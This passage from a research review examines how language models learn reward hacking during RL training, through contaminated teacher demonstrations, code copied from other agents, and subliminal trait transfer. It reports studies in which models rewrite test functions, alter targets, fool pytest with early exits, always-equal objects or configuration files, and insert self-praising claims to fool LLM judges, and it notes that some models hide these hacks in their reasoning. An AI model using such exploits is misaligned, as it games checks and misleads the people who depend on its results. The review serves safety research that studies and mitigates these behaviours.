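To separate the effect of contamination from that of the amount of data, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the number of demonstrations at 2,000 and replaced honest ones with exploits until exploits made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the set. More contamination made the exploit appear sooner in all three students. Llama-3.2-3B ended up using the exploit in about 80% of attempts at every contamination level. But at 5% contamination, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%, compared with 45–52% at the higher levels.

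Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% after imitating the full dataset, which had about 190 exploits, but reached about 80% with a smaller dataset that had 100. The proportion of exploits therefore seems to matter more than their number. However, the smaller dataset also had only 1,900 honest solutions, compared with about 15,400 in the full one, so the student probably learned less about playing the game and had more to gain from cheating. In the larger run, the honest demonstrations may have discouraged cheating by making honest attempts succeed more often.

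### The form of the exploit

Demonstrations also appear to affect how a student cheats. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's exploits, rewrote the checking function in nearly every exploit. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had discovered cheating through RL alone, always changed the target instead of the function. For example, given 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, it tried a few sums, settled on 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175, and set the target to 175.

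The two students differ in size and in how much of the network was trainable, so the demonstrations might not explain the whole difference, but they are still the most likely source of such a uniform habit. One particular exploit had become the larger student's default. That student cheated 96% of the time when it always chose its most likely next token and 85% when it sampled normally, while the smaller one cheated about 60% of the time either way.

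The tendency carried over to other tasks, though in a different form. Khalifa and colleagues tested three students on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, showing them up to three tests for each problem and hiding the rest. They used GPT-5-nano to detect solutions that copied the visible answers or returned a fixed value. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4% to 41% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When asked for a number's largest divisor other than the number itself, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote a function that always returned 1, which was right for both visible examples. Qwen3-8B cheated in 3% of cases after SFT and in 17% after RL, so most of its increase came from RL on a game that has little to do with these problems. On harder LeetCode problems, the final rates were 10–14%.

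GPT-5-nano's verdicts agreed only moderately to substantially with human annotators', so the exact percentages are uncertain. However, the increases are too large for this disagreement to fully explain.

### Teacher answers that invite an exploit

Demonstrations that don't cheat can still make a model more likely to cheat. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), Wang, Shi and colleagues train models to answer scientific questions. A language model judges each answer against a rubric, checking a list of criteria one by one, and the reward is based on the results. An answer that merely claims to meet the criteria can fool the judge.

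Only the teacher sees the rubric. In one version, the student imitates answers the teacher wrote to satisfy the rubric, then goes through RL. In the other, the student first learns by on-policy distillation, on answers it writes itself, then goes through the same RL. After 600 RL steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of answers in the first version for statements about their own correctness, length or compliance, compared with 1.7% in the second. One answer about a physics derivation included a statement that it was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric, and the judge gave it full marks.

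When Wang and colleagues told the judge to ignore such claims in the flagged answers, the imitating student's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the other student's barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889. Both had the same teacher, so how a student learns from a teacher can determine whether it acquires an exploit. Imitation plausibly taught the student to write about criteria it could not see, and RL then reinforced this writing because it earned reward by itself. Developers who screen demonstrations for open cheating would probably have accepted these answers.

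### Clean demonstrations in Countdown-Code

Khalifa and colleagues also removed every exploit from the demonstrations and repeated SFT and RL with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Exploits stayed near zero throughout RL, and true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition. With the contaminated demonstrations, penalizing the student for each detected exploit had brought the exploit rate below 20% and let true reward recover. Telling the student not to touch the tests also stopped the exploits, but it ruined honest performance, and true reward fell to zero under the stricter of two warnings.

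The clean run is strong evidence that the cheating demonstrations caused the exploit, because almost everything else about the training was the same. It is much weaker evidence that clean demonstrations protect a student, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had not exploited the task under RL alone, so there was no exploit for them to prevent.

A more informative test would give the clean demonstrations to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which do learn to cheat by themselves. The contamination experiment gives some indication of what might happen. After RL alone, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct cheated on about 60% of problems. After SFT on 2,000 demonstrations, 95% of them honest, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at 19%. This may be the same instruction-tuned model, since the only other 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model listed as trained is the Coder version. If so, mostly honest demonstrations cut cheating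 by about two thirds. However, one figure comes from a final evaluation and the other from a training curve, so the comparison justifies running the test but doesn't establish its result.

Even a positive result would concern only demonstrations before RL, not during it.

### Why the reward record is not enough

Moya and colleagues prove that developers can't, in general, replace demonstrations by detecting exploits from the training data itself. Suppose a grader accepts two kinds of solution, A and B. In one case A is correct and B is an exploit, and in the other the reverse is true. The prompts, attempts and rewards are identical in both cases, so any update that makes exploits rarer in the first makes correct solutions rarer in the second. A KL penalty has the same limit because it depends only on the policy and the reward.

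A guarantee therefore requires information from outside the reward. Moya and colleagues audit particular accepted attempts to check whether they are really correct. In their experiments, this reduced exploits and increased correct answers.

Verified demonstrations provide some of the same information, because they show that certain solutions are correct, but they do not label the student's own attempts. A thousand honest Countdown solutions show that solving the puzzle is acceptable, but not that rewriting the test is unacceptable. An imitation loss discourages rewriting the test only indirectly, because raising the probability of the demonstrated solutions takes probability away from other outputs. A method that uses only the demonstrations' scores lacks even this indirect effect.

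### Aiming for the demonstrations' reward

Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method of that kind. Their Reward Calibration from Demonstration doesn't ask the student to maximise the reward R. It asks for the same reward as a human demonstration y_d for the same prompt:

$$R_{\text{RCfD}}(x,y)=-\big(R(x,y)-R(x,y_d)\big)^2$$

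The student never imitates the text of the demonstration, and has nothing to gain from scoring higher than a person did.

In the clearest test, Llama 2 7B continued film reviews from their first ten tokens, and a small classifier rewarded it for positive sentiment. A larger Llama model then judged whether each review was positive ("success") and whether a person could have written it ("naturalness").

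| Training | Classifier reward | Success | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviews, for comparison | 2.01 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| None | 1.10 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| SFT | 1.58 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| RL | 2.96 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| RL with KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 2.52 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| RL with KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 2.01 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Reward calibration | 1.97 | 0.93 | 0.68 |

Ordinary RL earned far more reward than people did and produced text that almost never passed as human. Calibration avoided this and beat SFT on both measures. A KL penalty of the right size did at least as well, so calibration's main advantage is that developers don't have to search for that size.

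The method makes the student resemble its teacher only in respects that some reward measures. In a second task, Rita and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. Its average reward was 4.17, close to the demonstrations' 4.14, but its summaries averaged 138 tokens, compared with 40 for those written by people. The reward did not measure length. After Rita and colleagues added length as a second reward to calibrate, the model's average fell to 39 tokens.

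The effect of calibration on an exploit depends on whether the exploit scores higher than honest work. Suppose an honest demonstration earns 0.6 because it runs out of time on some tests, and an exploit earns 1. The calibrated reward is 0 for an attempt that matches the demonstration and −0.16 for the exploit, so it favors honest work. But a failure gets −0.36, so a student that can't do the honest work still does better by cheating. In a pass-or-fail task like Countdown-Code, an honest demonstration and an exploit both earn 1. The formula then gives 0 for any pass and −1 for any failure, which is the original reward minus 1, so calibration would have no effect on training.

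*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) argues on theoretical grounds that adding an SFT loss to training on a reward model in effect protects against the worst plausible version of that model. The argument covers errors caused by the reward model learning from limited data. A grader that runs whatever test file it receives has a different fault, which more data would not correct.

### Anchoring the student to its own earlier behaviour

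A developer can also keep the student close to a model that doesn't cheat, without using a teacher. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this in the environment from *Steering RL Training*, where Qwen3-4B can pass by defining its own `run_tests()`. The paper's theory is that a model has a default character, which it shows when no system prompt assigns it a role, and that this character influences its behaviour under every other prompt. On this theory, if RL changes the default character, a learned exploit spreads widely across prompts.

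Zhao and colleagues therefore run RL under a system prompt that casts the model as a programmer. At each step the student also writes responses without a system prompt, and a KL penalty discourages it from departing from what the initial model would have written. They call this persona-preserving regularisation. The table shows results under the training prompt, in per cent.

| Training | Correct solutions | Exploits |
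|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 0.0 |
| GRPO | 45.4 | 49.8 |
| GRPO with KL penalty under the training prompt | 40.7 | 0.0 |
| GRPO with a prompt that encourages hacking during training | 39.1 | 42.7 |
| GRPO with persona-preserving regularisation | 44.2 | 0.2 |

With a coefficient of 0.05, both penalties practically eliminated exploits. The ordinary penalty also suppressed most of the improvement in honest work, while the persona-preserving one kept most of it. Accuracy varied by several points between repeated runs, so this difference between the penalties is less certain than the drop in exploits. Under three other system prompts, the model trained with plain GRPO cheated in 42–55% of responses, even when the prompt prohibited it, while the regularised model never cheated.

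These rates count only responses that overwrite the tests and fail the problem, so they miss any that overwrite the tests but also solve it.

The ordinary penalty's success is surprising given the formula for the optimum. Suppose the exploit starts at 0.09% and always earns one point, while honest attempts pass 40% of the time. With β at 0.05, a student at the optimum would use the exploit about 150 times as often as it made an honest attempt. The student never got near that optimum, so the penalties probably worked by keeping the exploit too rare for RL to reinforce. Zhao and colleagues suggest the same explanation for their own method. Neither penalty has been shown to reverse an exploit that a student already uses reliably.

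An anchor of this kind requires fewer resources than demonstrations and doesn't introduce a teacher's flaws, but it preserves whatever the initial model does. That helps in this experiment because Qwen3-4B almost never cheated before RL. A model that had imitated o4-mini's contaminated solutions would make a worse anchor, and no initial model can supply an honest strategy that it lacks.

Zhao and colleagues also used SFT to teach models to cheat on coding tasks under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". In some runs, they mixed in clean examples, which were the initial model's own responses to requests without a system prompt. Adding these examples reduced Qwen3-4B's cheating under other prompts from 69.5% to 9.2%, but increased it under the training prompt from 69.0% to 85.1%. The clean examples mostly confined the cheating to the training prompt instead of removing it. Similarly, if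 demonstrations mixed into RL differ visibly from the student's ordinary tasks, the student could learn to be honest on prompts that look like the demonstrations and cheat on the rest.

### Real data in every RL step for video models

The closest thing to a test of demonstrations during RL with exploitable rewards comes from video and image generation. *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng et al., 2025) trains diffusion models, which generate images and videos by gradually removing noise. The rewards come from other networks that score visual quality, motion and agreement with the prompt. These scores are reliable only for fairly realistic videos, and a model can raise them with garish colours or by ignoring part of the request.

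In each step, Ye and colleagues' method combines a reward term for the model's own videos with the standard training loss on existing videos, the diffusion equivalent of an SFT loss. They compared it with DanceGRPO, which used no KL penalty, and FlowGRPO, which used one. Fifteen researchers voted on about 9,600 pairs of videos without knowing which method had made them.

On a 2-billion-parameter text-to-video model, DanceGRPO raised the reward from 0.41 to 0.72 and the new method raised it to 0.60, but voters preferred the new method's videos to DanceGRPO's by 10.5 percentage points. They also preferred the new method's videos to those from FlowGRPO and the original model, both in this setup and in seven other combinations of model size, reward and input. DanceGRPO raised its average reward by letting agreement with the prompt fall, while the new method improved all three components of the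 reward. In longer runs, voters preferred the original model's videos to those from DanceGRPO and FlowGRPO.

Ye and colleagues argue that the older penalty is flawed because it is computed on the model's own samples. Once training has pushed the model towards strange images, the reference model has to evaluate images it never learned to handle, and its estimates are unreliable. A loss computed on existing data doesn't have this problem.

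Their theorem states that the optimum is the data distribution multiplied by exp(R/β), so an output that never occurs in the data would have zero probability, whatever its reward. But the theorem requires transforming the reward first, and the algorithm they run omits this step. Without it, the optimum behaves as it does under the fixed-weight imitation loss in the three-option model, where an exploit can survive if its reward advantage is large enough.

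This is encouraging evidence that imitation throughout RL can limit exploitation, but it doesn't carry over directly to language models. Over-colouring in video is a matter of degree, whereas rewriting a test is a distinct strategy that a student either uses or doesn't. The experiment also lacks a comparison with ordinary SFT-then-RL. Ye and colleagues tried SFT first but kept the loss on existing data during the RL stage, and rewards were similar with and without the initial SFT. In a test on images containing text, they generated the regularising data with the initial model, and voters still preferred the results to DanceGRPO's by 53 points. Staying close to earlier behaviour may therefore matter more than human-made examples.

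### The missing experiment

As of early December 2026, no published experiment seems to have mixed honest demonstrations into a language model's RL batches while the model could exploit its reward. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (November 2026) reviews other ways to intervene during training, such as changing the prompts, steering the model's internal activity and supervising its reasoning, but its list does not include honest demonstrations.

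Countdown-Code would be a suitable place to start. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learns to cheat there without help, the true reward is exact, and no experiment by Khalifa and colleagues took more than 60 hours on two graphics processors. Their dataset already includes about 15,400 honest solutions by o4-mini. Every group of runs would use the same student, problems and reward:

- RL alone, to establish how often the exploit appears.
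- SFT on honest demonstrations, then RL without them.
- One honest demonstration and seven rollouts in each group, as in LUFFY. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) reproduced that recipe with no KL penalty and also settled on 0.1 for the constant in the shaping function.
- RL with a separate SFT loss on the same demonstrations, at a constant weight.
- RL with the same loss on the initial model's own honest solutions, to check whether a teacher adds anything to an anchor.

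The second group should see as many demonstration tokens as the third and fourth, at a comparable learning rate. Otherwise the effect of when demonstrations are given can't be separated from the effect of how many are given, as happened in the comparisons between LUFFY and SFT-then-RL. The demonstrations should also use exactly the same prompts and file format as the student's other problems, so that the student can't learn to be honest only where it recognises the teacher's material.

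A separate test would vary when the demonstrations begin. In half of the runs, they would be present from the first step. In the others, they would begin only once the student cheats in half of its attempts. Based on the calculations for the three-option model, the LUFFY group should do much better with the early start, because a demonstration has no advantage over seven successful exploits. The constant SFT loss should still work after the late start if its weight is large enough. If both methods fail after the late start, demonstrations may be able to prevent cheating but not reverse it.

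Researchers should also vary problem difficulty, since an exploit keeps its full advantage on problems the student cannot solve. Averaging results over easy and hard problems could hide that a method works only on the easy ones.

The main result should be the share of the student's own rollouts in each category: honest solutions, rewritten tests, altered targets and failures. Correct solutions that also rewrite the test need a separate category. These counts must exclude demonstrations, which would make a batch look more honest even if the student had not changed. A final phase would remove the demonstrations and continue RL to test whether the student keeps using the honest strategy.

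Each group needs many runs, because chance affects when a student first finds an exploit. With ten runs per group, a fall from eight exploiting runs to three would be weak evidence, since chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. A second environment, such as the one with `run_tests()`, would show whether the result depends on the game. It might, because honest demonstrations can teach most of the steps an exploit requires, as they did for R2D3's sensor trick. In Countdown-Code they may instead steer the student away from the exploit, because every honest solution returns an unaltered copy of the test.

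## Experiments on flaws passed from teacher to student

Testing honest demonstrations requires a teacher whose solutions are honest, but teachers have flaws too. OpenAI's o4-mini cheated in about 1.2% of its passing Countdown solutions, and a developer could find those cases because a program can check each solution exactly. Other flaws are harder to find. A teacher may reason about how to cheat and then write a correct program, and some traits can pass to a student through lists of numbers alone.

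### Cheating in plain view

School of Reward Hacks, a 2025 dataset by Taylor and colleagues, contains short, low-stakes tasks such as writing a poem or a small function. In each example, the assistant games the stated criterion for a good answer. The examples contain no other obvious misbehaviour, so researchers can use them to test whether a student that learns to cheat on small tasks also gets worse in other ways.

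Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 970 of these examples. Each one carried an *inoculation prompt*, an instruction that openly asks for the unwanted behaviour. Here it told the model to care only about passing the grading script. The hope is that the student will associate cheating with the instruction and behave well without it. When the student was asked open-ended questions with the inoculation prompt in place, a judge model rated 6.7% of its answers as misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. The cheating had hardly spread into other misbehaviour, although the inoculation prompt may have helped to contain it. The amount of spread also varies between models, as it did when EleutherAI fine-tuned models on known exploits.

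One remedy for visible cheating is to keep only the demonstrations that earn the true reward, which was enough in Countdown-Code. But this filter leaves no demonstrations for problems the teacher could not solve honestly. If the student can't solve those problems either, it starts RL without an honest example for them, and these are the problems where an exploit has the greatest advantage.

Some teachers are honest but clumsy. For these, Nair and colleagues proposed the *Q-filter* in 2018, which applies the imitation loss only where a critic rates the teacher's action above the student's own. Jeong, Springenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation from Suboptimal Experts*, use a close relative of it for simulated robots. Their teachers are simple controllers that guide an arm through set positions and may complete only part of a task. The student maximises

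$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[Q(s,a)\ge \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}Q(s,a')\big]\,\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big]$$

where Q is the critic's estimate of future reward and the inner bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The student therefore copies an action only if its estimated value is at least the average value of the student's current choices.

This filter protects the student from a teacher's mistakes but not from a faulty reward, because the critic learns from that same reward. The equivalent in GRPO would be to drop demonstrations with negative advantages. In the earlier group with five exploits, two failures and an honest demonstration with a reward of 0.6, this would prevent an update away from honest work, but it would also remove the only honest example. A demonstration that exploited the reward would pass the filter.

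### Exploits that models copy from code they read

A model can also adopt an exploit just by reading another model's work, without training on it. A teacher that writes demonstrations in a shared codebase may therefore pass on cheating that it didn't invent. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained agents that cheat and then observed what other models copied from them.

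Four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters went through 500 steps of GRPO on competition programming problems. A common testing tool, pytest, graded their programs. A submission could fool it in three ways:

- It could end the program with a success code before any test failed.
- It could return an object that counts as equal to everything.
- It could add a configuration file that makes pytest report failures as passes.

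Before RL, the models trained on synthetic documents about the testing environment and then went through ordinary instruction tuning. The RL prompt contained no mention of cheating, yet all four models learned to cheat. Hu and colleagues counted a submission as a confirmed hack if it contained one of the three tricks, passed pytest and failed a stricter grader that called the function directly.

Two of the trained models served as sources. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mainly used the configuration file, and Gemma-3-12B mainly used the early exit. Fourteen models each read up to ten of a source's passing submissions to other problems before writing their own. The table shows the percentage of these new submissions that were confirmed hacks for five of the fourteen models.

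| Model that read ten submissions | Source: Qwen, configuration file | Source: Gemma, early exit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 18.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 12.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Most of the open models stayed near zero, so a more capable teacher is not necessarily a safer one. Hu and colleagues suggest that the configuration file spreads more easily because it looks like reusable testing equipment. GPT-5.5 was less resistant when its first attempt failed and it saw the error report. In those episodes, it went on to hack 24.9% of the time after reading ten of the Qwen source's submissions.

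An exploit can also outlast its source. In further tests, each agent's passing submissions became the reference material for the next agent, and only the first agent saw the source's code. If a small share x of the passing submissions are hacks, an agent that reads k of them sees one hack with a probability of about kx. Let θ be the probability that it then copies the hack, and u its pass rate when it sees no hacks. The share in the next round is then approximately

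$$x_{\text{next}}\approx\frac{k\theta}{u}\,x$$

With five references, hacks spread if the agent copies them more than 8% of the time at a pass rate of 40%, or more than 18% of the time at a pass rate of 90%. Hacks spread more easily on hard problems because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute them. When Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on problems it could solve at most half the time, the early exit became more common along the chain, and the comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive.

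Filtering such work is difficult. The Llama and Gemma models' written reasoning almost always hid or disguised their hacks, so a filter has to examine the code. Separate reviewer models blocked most hacks but also rejected some honest solutions, and most reviewers let more hacks through when they could see that the submission had passed pytest. Even the stricter grader accepted programs with hard-coded test answers, so a filter on true reward can only be as good as the measure of true reward.

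Using several teachers offers some protection. Hu and colleagues gave models one solution from a hacking agent and three from clean agents, and asked them to write the final submission. When a clean agent's solution had also passed pytest, almost no final submissions were hacks. When only the hacking agent's solution had passed, several of the models still submitted hacks. Like the filter, a group of teachers helps least on the hardest problems.

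### Correct answers with suspect reasoning

Filtering a teacher's demonstrations by outcome can miss flaws in how the teacher reached those outcomes. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems in which one of the visible test cases was wrong, so a program could pass every test only by treating that case as an exception. With a system prompt that encouraged this hack, the model used it 28% of the time. They then removed every hack, first by choosing honest answers from ten attempts per problem, then with a judge model and manual checks, which left 146 solutions.

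After fine-tuning on these solutions without the encouraging prompt, GPT-4o-mini hacked significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When the prompt stayed in the training data, hacking fell. The solutions were the same in both runs, so their correctness can't explain the difference.

The written reasoning is a likely explanation. Half of the solutions mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. In one example, the reasoning described a possible workaround for the wrong test before the correct program was written. A student that imitates this text under a neutral prompt learns to mention the tests unasked, and may then act on that reasoning. There was no control run trained on the programs alone.

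The same data raised hacking in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. Demonstrations in which the teacher considers cheating and rejects it may therefore still improve a student that already cheats. All three models hacked more after this training than after training with the original prompt kept in place.

*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes a method in which the model generates answers under instructions that discourage misbehaviour, then trains on them as if the instructions had permitted it. According to the paper, this prevents models from learning to write special-case code to pass incorrect tests or to overwrite evaluation functions. A developer could do the same with demonstrations by telling the teacher not to cheat, then replacing that instruction in the student's training data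 with one that permits cheating.

### Subliminal learning

A student can acquire a teacher's trait, including a flaw, from data that have no apparent connection with it. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 as *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The student, which starts from the same base model, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers without seeing the system prompt. It often names cats when asked afterwards about its favourite animal.

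Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that offers an explanation. Suppose teacher and student start from the same parameters, and one small gradient step towards the trait moves the teacher by Δ_T. The student then takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs on any inputs at all. For a squared-error loss, the student's step Δ_S satisfies

$$\Delta_S=\varepsilon J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T,\qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T=\varepsilon\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2\ge 0$$

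where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters and ε is the step size. The student never moves against the direction that gave the teacher its trait, whatever the inputs are about. The shared starting point is essential, because the same J has to describe how both models' outputs change. For a student that starts elsewhere, the product can have either sign.

The theorem covers a single step and doesn't give the size of the effect. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested the effect over many steps with a small image classifier. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student saw only random noise and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs, which don't correspond to any digit. It still classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

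The student's updates pointed only very slightly in the direction that would improve digit recognition, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but the effect accumulated. When Kitkana and Arora removed the component in that direction from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. This requires knowing the trait in advance. A KL penalty that kept the student near its starting model early in training and then faded left accuracy at 49%. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method for finding and preventing such transfer when the developer doesn't know which trait to look for.

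A teacher can also pass on a tendency to cheat through lists of numbers. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a chess environment in which a model can win only by hacking the game, for example by overwriting the position on the board. They steered Qwen3.6-27B by adding a fixed vector to its internal activity, which made it try to cheat in nearly every game. This steered teacher then continued 100,000 lists of numbers. Students trained on the lists tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model without this training and at most 7.3% for students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers.

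However, these students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which contain much more information than the numbers it wrote. Ordinary demonstrations contain only the text. Dubiński and colleagues transferred another hidden behaviour, answering in French whenever the prompt contains a woman's name, through sampled numbers alone. This took 50 times as many lists and had a weaker effect.

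### When subliminal transfer fails

Nief and colleagues found no transfer when they trained all of the student's weights. Transfer occurred only with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small addition to each weight matrix, and was strongest when that addition was of intermediate size, or *rank*. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found instead that transfer grew steadily stronger as the rank fell. They also found that full fine-tuning could transfer a trait, but needed orders of magnitude more data.

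The next table compares conditions where transfer was strong with those where it was weak. In the letter-counting row, the teacher had learned to count letters accurately, and the student trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions.

| Study and trait | Stronger transfer | Weaker transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues: naming cats | 87% with rank-1 LoRA | 3% with full fine-tuning |
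| Nief and colleagues: mentioning wolves | 50.4% with the system prompt used in training | 12.9% with no system prompt |
| Dubiński and colleagues: French after a woman's name | 23.5% from the teacher's probabilities | 8.5% from sampled numbers |
| Dubiński and colleagues: letter counting | from 27.3% to 44.1% with the same base model | from 9.8% to 9.5% with a different one |

The kind of trait probably also matters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the student learns an internal vector that imitates the teacher's prompt, and that only semantically meaningful vectors transfer a trait. But Dubiński and colleagues found that a single vector couldn't fully reproduce what their best letter-counting student had learned, so this account may not cover every case.

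Keeping a student close to its starting model may not protect it from a teacher's hidden influence. Feng and colleagues found that penalties on the size of the student's weight changes increased this influence, although they had expected such restrictions to limit it. They also studied a related method in which a model with a hidden preference helps select training pairs from an existing dataset. A stronger KL penalty towards the reference model increased transfer there too. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same happens with the KL penalty in GRPO.

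Using a teacher from another model family is the best-supported remedy for subliminal transfer, but it doesn't prevent it completely. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared many pairs of small models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference for the target animal than every control student, and the median increase among those students was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different architectures, only 14% did, with a median increase among them of 2.5 points. But changing the model family doesn't protect against visible flaws. The Qwen models in Countdown-Code learned to cheat from o4-mini, a teacher from another company.

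### Flaws in on-policy distillation

A student can pick up a teacher's preferences through on-policy distillation, even though it writes all of the training text itself instead of copying the teacher's. Tang and colleagues tested this with teachers that preferred a particular animal. The students continued passages from ordinary documents, and a filter removed any text that mentioned the animal or related words. The preference still transferred, and in fewer training steps than through lists of numbers.

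In a variant with a teacher that preferred bears, Tang and colleagues used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position. When they also removed animal names from the loss, transfer fell sharply but didn't disappear. Much of the signal had come from the teacher's probabilities for animal words that never appeared in the training text, so a developer who read only that text would miss it.

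A student can pick up its teacher's way of reasoning even when this makes the student less accurate. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) used a frozen copy of the student as the teacher and gave it the correct solution. They used Qwen3 models, which can either reason at length before answering or respond more directly. When students that reasoned at length learned from a teacher in the direct mode, their average accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 53.5% to 36.6%, and their answers became 26% shorter.

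Distillation can also fail to correct the student's own flaws. Chen and colleagues, in their work on mixing teacher and student probabilities, explain that a teacher gives unreliable guidance on text it would rarely write itself. If it penalises repetition too weakly, the student repeats itself in the next round and receives the same weak correction. By the end of ordinary on-policy distillation, the teacher's continuations of the student's text scored clearly worse than its continuations of its own text on about 24% of prompts. With mixed rollouts, this figure stayed near zero.

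### Clean data that strengthens a flaw

Clarke and colleagues found cases where adding clean data caused a student to pick up its teacher's flaw, so in mixed-policy training the student's own clean attempts may not protect it from flaws in the teacher's solutions. They told Qwen3-8B always to answer in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the student answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

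Longer training did not cause this, because the same number of steps on the original 5,000 lists still produced no German. Twenty times as many of the German-prompted lists produced at most 4%. Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the flawed lists, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so either could account for the teacher's hidden tendency. Training attributes it mostly to the task, since that takes a smaller change to the model, and it then has no effect on ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task without the tendency, which leaves the name as the explanation. The model predicts that the student will show a fraction

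$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

of the teacher's trait when someone mentions Michael. Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of flawed and clean examples, and q measures how closely their tasks match, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500 and perfectly matching tasks, L is about 3% for the 5,000 flawed lists alone and about 76% with the 100,000 clean ones.

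The effect depends on a feature that separates flawed data from clean data. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from every prompt, German answers disappeared in all nine versions of the experiment they tried. Clean data on unrelated tasks had no such effect in the number experiment.

They also diluted School of Reward Hacks by replacing 80% of the hacks with the untrained model's own answers to similar tasks under a normal assistant prompt, keeping the training set the same size. Misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt rose from 6.7% to 15.7%, even though the student saw far fewer hacks. The rate under the normal prompt was only 4.5%, so testing without the inoculation prompt would have missed the change.

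Mixed-policy training could create similar conditions if the teacher's solutions have a distinctive prompt or format that the student's rollouts lack. Clarke and colleagues see a comparable risk in distillation from several specialised teachers. The student might, for example, show the coding teacher's flaw only on coding tasks, because data from the other teachers would provide the contrast. They suggest removing or standardising anything that identifies an example's source, but haven't tested this. Using several teachers can still help in other circumstances. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment by Schrodi and colleagues in which drawing a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly eliminated subliminal transfer. All the language-model results on dilution come from supervised fine-tuning of two small models, so it's unclear how strong the effect would be in RL.

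### What later RL does to an inherited flaw

RL can directly strengthen or weaken a flaw only when the flaw appears in the model's attempts. If the flaw earns extra reward, RL tends to amplify it, as it did with the rare exploits that students inherited in Countdown-Code. Hu and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Hacks spread strongly to other models only from agents that had both read about the testing tricks and gone through RL. Agents that had done only one of these passed on almost none. Clean instruction tuning between the reading and RL did not prevent the spread. In separate runs where the prompt described the tricks and prohibited them, hacking started later and was less common, but still emerged.

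A flaw that lowers reward should become rarer, but RL may not remove it completely. Suppose 10% of attempts show a bad habit and pass 30% of the time, while the others pass 50% of the time. In the softmax model, the push against the habit is its probability times its advantage, or 0.1 × −0.18 = −0.018. Once the habit is down to 1% of attempts, the push shrinks to about −0.002. If the habit doesn't affect reward at all, RL can make it more common, as happened with the trivial formatting conventions in *Echo Chamber*.

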